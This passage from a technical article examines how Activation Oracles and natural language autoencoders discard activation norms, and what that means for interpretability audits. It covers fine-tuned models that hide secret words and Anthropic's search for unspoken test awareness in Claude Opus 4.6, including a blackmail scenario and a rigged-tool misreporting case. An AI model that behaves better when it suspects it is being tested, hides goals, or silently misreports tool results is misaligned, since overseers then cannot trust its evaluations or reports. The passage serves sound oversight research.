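A random vector of the same length, f_i‖d_i‖, can serve as the control. Even then, other components may compensate for the missing feature and hide its effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, which Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. An edit can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, which an auditor could mistake for the one the model normally uses.

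## Verbal explanations of rescaled activations

An SAE can identify only the features it has learned, whereas a language model trained to read activations can describe them in ordinary English. Karvonen and colleagues introduced one such method, Activation Oracles, in December 2025, and Anthropic published another, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in May 2026. Both methods discard an activation's norm before passing the activation to the model that describes it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this changes an audit's findings.

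### How an activation enters the prompt

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the audited model, further trained to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, such as what secret word the model is hiding. After the oracle's second layer, the software applies the rule given earlier, h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖, where h is the placeholder's vector and v is the activation. The added vector has length ‖h‖, whatever the length of v. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), the method adds to h instead of overwriting it because overwriting made the norms at the placeholder positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training.

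An NLA needs no question. It pairs a verbaliser, which writes a description of the activation, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbaliser receives this vector in place of the placeholder's embedding:

e = α × v/‖v‖

The constant α is the same for every activation. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting it near the 75th percentile of the activation norms at the chosen layer.

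Doubling the activation changes neither input, because 2v/‖2v‖ = v/‖v‖. If the explainer describes an activation and its double differently, the difference comes from random sampling.

An NLA's training also does not reward it for conveying the norm. The training procedure compares the reconstruction and the original after scaling both to length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × cosine. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that this discards the reconstruction's length by construction. Anthropic's NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the rescaled activations, not the original ones. How much information the rescaling removes probably depends on the model. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has rare activations with norms far above the usual range.

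### Proportions within an activation

Rescaling preserves the relative strength of concepts within one activation. Suppose an activation contains 6 units of one concept and 2 of another, at right angles. After rescaling to length 1, it contains about 0.95 and 0.32, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. The explainer could distinguish this activation from one with 12 and 2 units, which has a different direction, but not from one with 12 and 4, which is identical after rescaling. The next sublayer of a pre-norm model would not distinguish the 6-and-2 activation from the 12-and-4 one either.

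Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reflect how concepts combine. They combined activations to form word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to NLAs for four open models. At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer, and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbaliser therefore responds to the signs in the sum. The experiment did not test whether a reader could recover a ratio such as 3 to 1 from the text.

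### Differences between two models

To find out what fine-tuning changed, an auditor can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and give the difference to an explainer. If one fine-tuning run moves the activation by 0.1 and another moves it by 10 in the same direction, rescaling makes the explainer's input the same for both.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the size of the change separately, using models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. Their measure is the squared distance between the two models' rescaled activations, divided by the original model's variance across neutral prompts. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ. The table gives the median for each model:

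| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

Taking square roots shows that the typical change was about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on prompts about the secret as on other prompts. The NLA would receive both changes rescaled to the same length.

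Rescaling can also enlarge a difference that training did not cause. Torrielli and colleagues found that switching to another implementation of attention changed the activations of Qwen3.6 27B, whose cosine similarity with the reference activations was only 0.87 to 0.97. At a cosine of 0.95 and equal norms, the difference is about 32% as long as the activation. After rescaling, an explainer would receive this difference at the same scale as one caused by harmful fine-tuning.

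Even so, the direction of a difference can reveal what a model was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on differences from models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice. The resulting audits averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the training. Only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably on unrelated questions, so identifying the subject did not show whether a model also misbehaved on other subjects. In a similar test by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, audits averaged 3.18 with oracles, 2.67 with NLAs and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models.

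### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

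Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this across 16 evaluations, using the 50-token method described earlier. A language model graded the explanations, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations, so the researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the evaluated model's outputs never expressed any suspicion.

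The noise floor is uncertain because it is based on two transcripts out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. A rate only slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of suspicion. The grader also counted phrases such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as suspicion. GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, but a model can recognise the style of a benchmark without believing that it is being tested.

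Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. First they steered the model with a vector that represents being tested, scaled to a tenth of the average activation norm in the middle layer. Steering towards the concept raised the measured suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This check is only partly independent, because adding a "test" vector to the activations could make the descriptions mention tests even if the model didn't use that vector.

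They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured suspicion stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

A third check tested whether the content of an explanation affects behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added that vector to the model's activations, which made odd answers more common. The reconstructor supplies only a direction, so the researchers had to choose the vector's magnitude. The result therefore supports the content of the explanation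 but does not measure how strongly the model represented it. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Confabulated details

NLA explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They could check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's thoughts.

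They applied this caution when Opus 4.6 seemed to misreport a tool's output. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the influence of SAE features supported part of this account. It showed that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

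Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use NLA explanations to distinguish a true account of a conversation from similar but false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations. In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Neither test compared explanations made with and without the norm, so the lost norm may not have contributed to these failures.

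### Whether counting mentions measures intensity

The number of tokens sampled heavily affects how many transcripts the NLA flags. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, the NLA would flag 39% of transcripts with a 50-token sample, and 92% if the chance were 5%. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that explanations named a model's secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. At either rate, a 50-token sample would almost always contain a mention, so the measure could not distinguish the two rates.

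The count can also be too low. On the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Fifty tokens were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long. Even the explanations for tokens right beside the model's statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

Other concepts in the activation may also affect the count. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that token positions that revealed a model's secret word tended not to reveal that the model was hiding something. They suggest that one dominant concept can crowd another out of a short description. If so, mentions of suspicion could become rarer because another concept had grown stronger.

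The steering experiments provide the best evidence that the count follows intensity. On the three alignment evaluations where suspicion was measurable before steering, it fell steadily as the researchers steered harder against it. But steering changes the activation's direction, so this evidence concerns the strength of suspicion relative to everything else in the activation. It does not show that the count responds to the activation's overall size.

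*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a graded score rather than an all-or-nothing count. It asks an Activation Oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then compares the logits of the two answers, averaging over both orders of the question. Doubling an activation would still not change its score.

An oracle's confidence also doesn't measure the strength of a concept. Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles to name a secret word and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct. Scoring each of 20 candidate words predicted correctness much better, with an AUROC above 0.92 for all four oracles. But that score estimates whether the answer is right, not how large a part the concept plays in the activation.

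When an explainer never mentions a concept, the reason may be a blind spot in the explainer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, a standard oracle named the word 94% of the time, but an oracle trained on a model hiding that word named it 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle.

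### Stronger injection

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, varied the strength s at which an oracle receives an activation:

h′ = h + s × ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Doubling the usual strength improved the hallucination score from 79% to 85%. The score averages four tests: avoiding obvious errors, identifying the subject, noticing missing information and predicting a hidden number. Performance on the whole benchmark improved only slightly.

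Injection strength may matter because a larger s brings the direction of h′ closer to that of v. If h and v are at right angles, the cosine between h′ and v is s/√(1 + s²), which is 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.89 at s = 2. The activation therefore makes up more of what the oracle's next sublayer receives when s is larger. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give tokens similar weight, and that a stronger injection helps counter this when one token carries most of the information.

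This experiment changed the scale of the explainer's input but did not restore the activation's original norm. Every activation received the same s, so v and 2v still produced identical inputs at either strength. The same is true of α in an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser is sensitive to α and suspect that a large value helps the activation pass through the early layers with little change.

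### Giving the explainer the true norm

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) comes closest to testing the true norm. It compares Activation Oracles with LatentQA, an earlier method that replaces the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. The two methods also inject activations at different layers, so a difference in their results could not isolate the effect of the norm.

Omitting the division might not be enough, because the explainer also has normalisation layers. Suppose an activation of length 100 is added to a placeholder vector of length 10 that is at right angles to it. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the activation. Doubling the activation raises this only to 0.999, so after normalisation the explainer's next sublayer would receive almost the same input.

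For a clearer test, researchers could include the norm as a number in the oracle's prompt. They could train one oracle with the correct numbers and another with shuffled numbers. They could then ask both to rank activations, or differences between models, whose effects on behaviour they had already measured.
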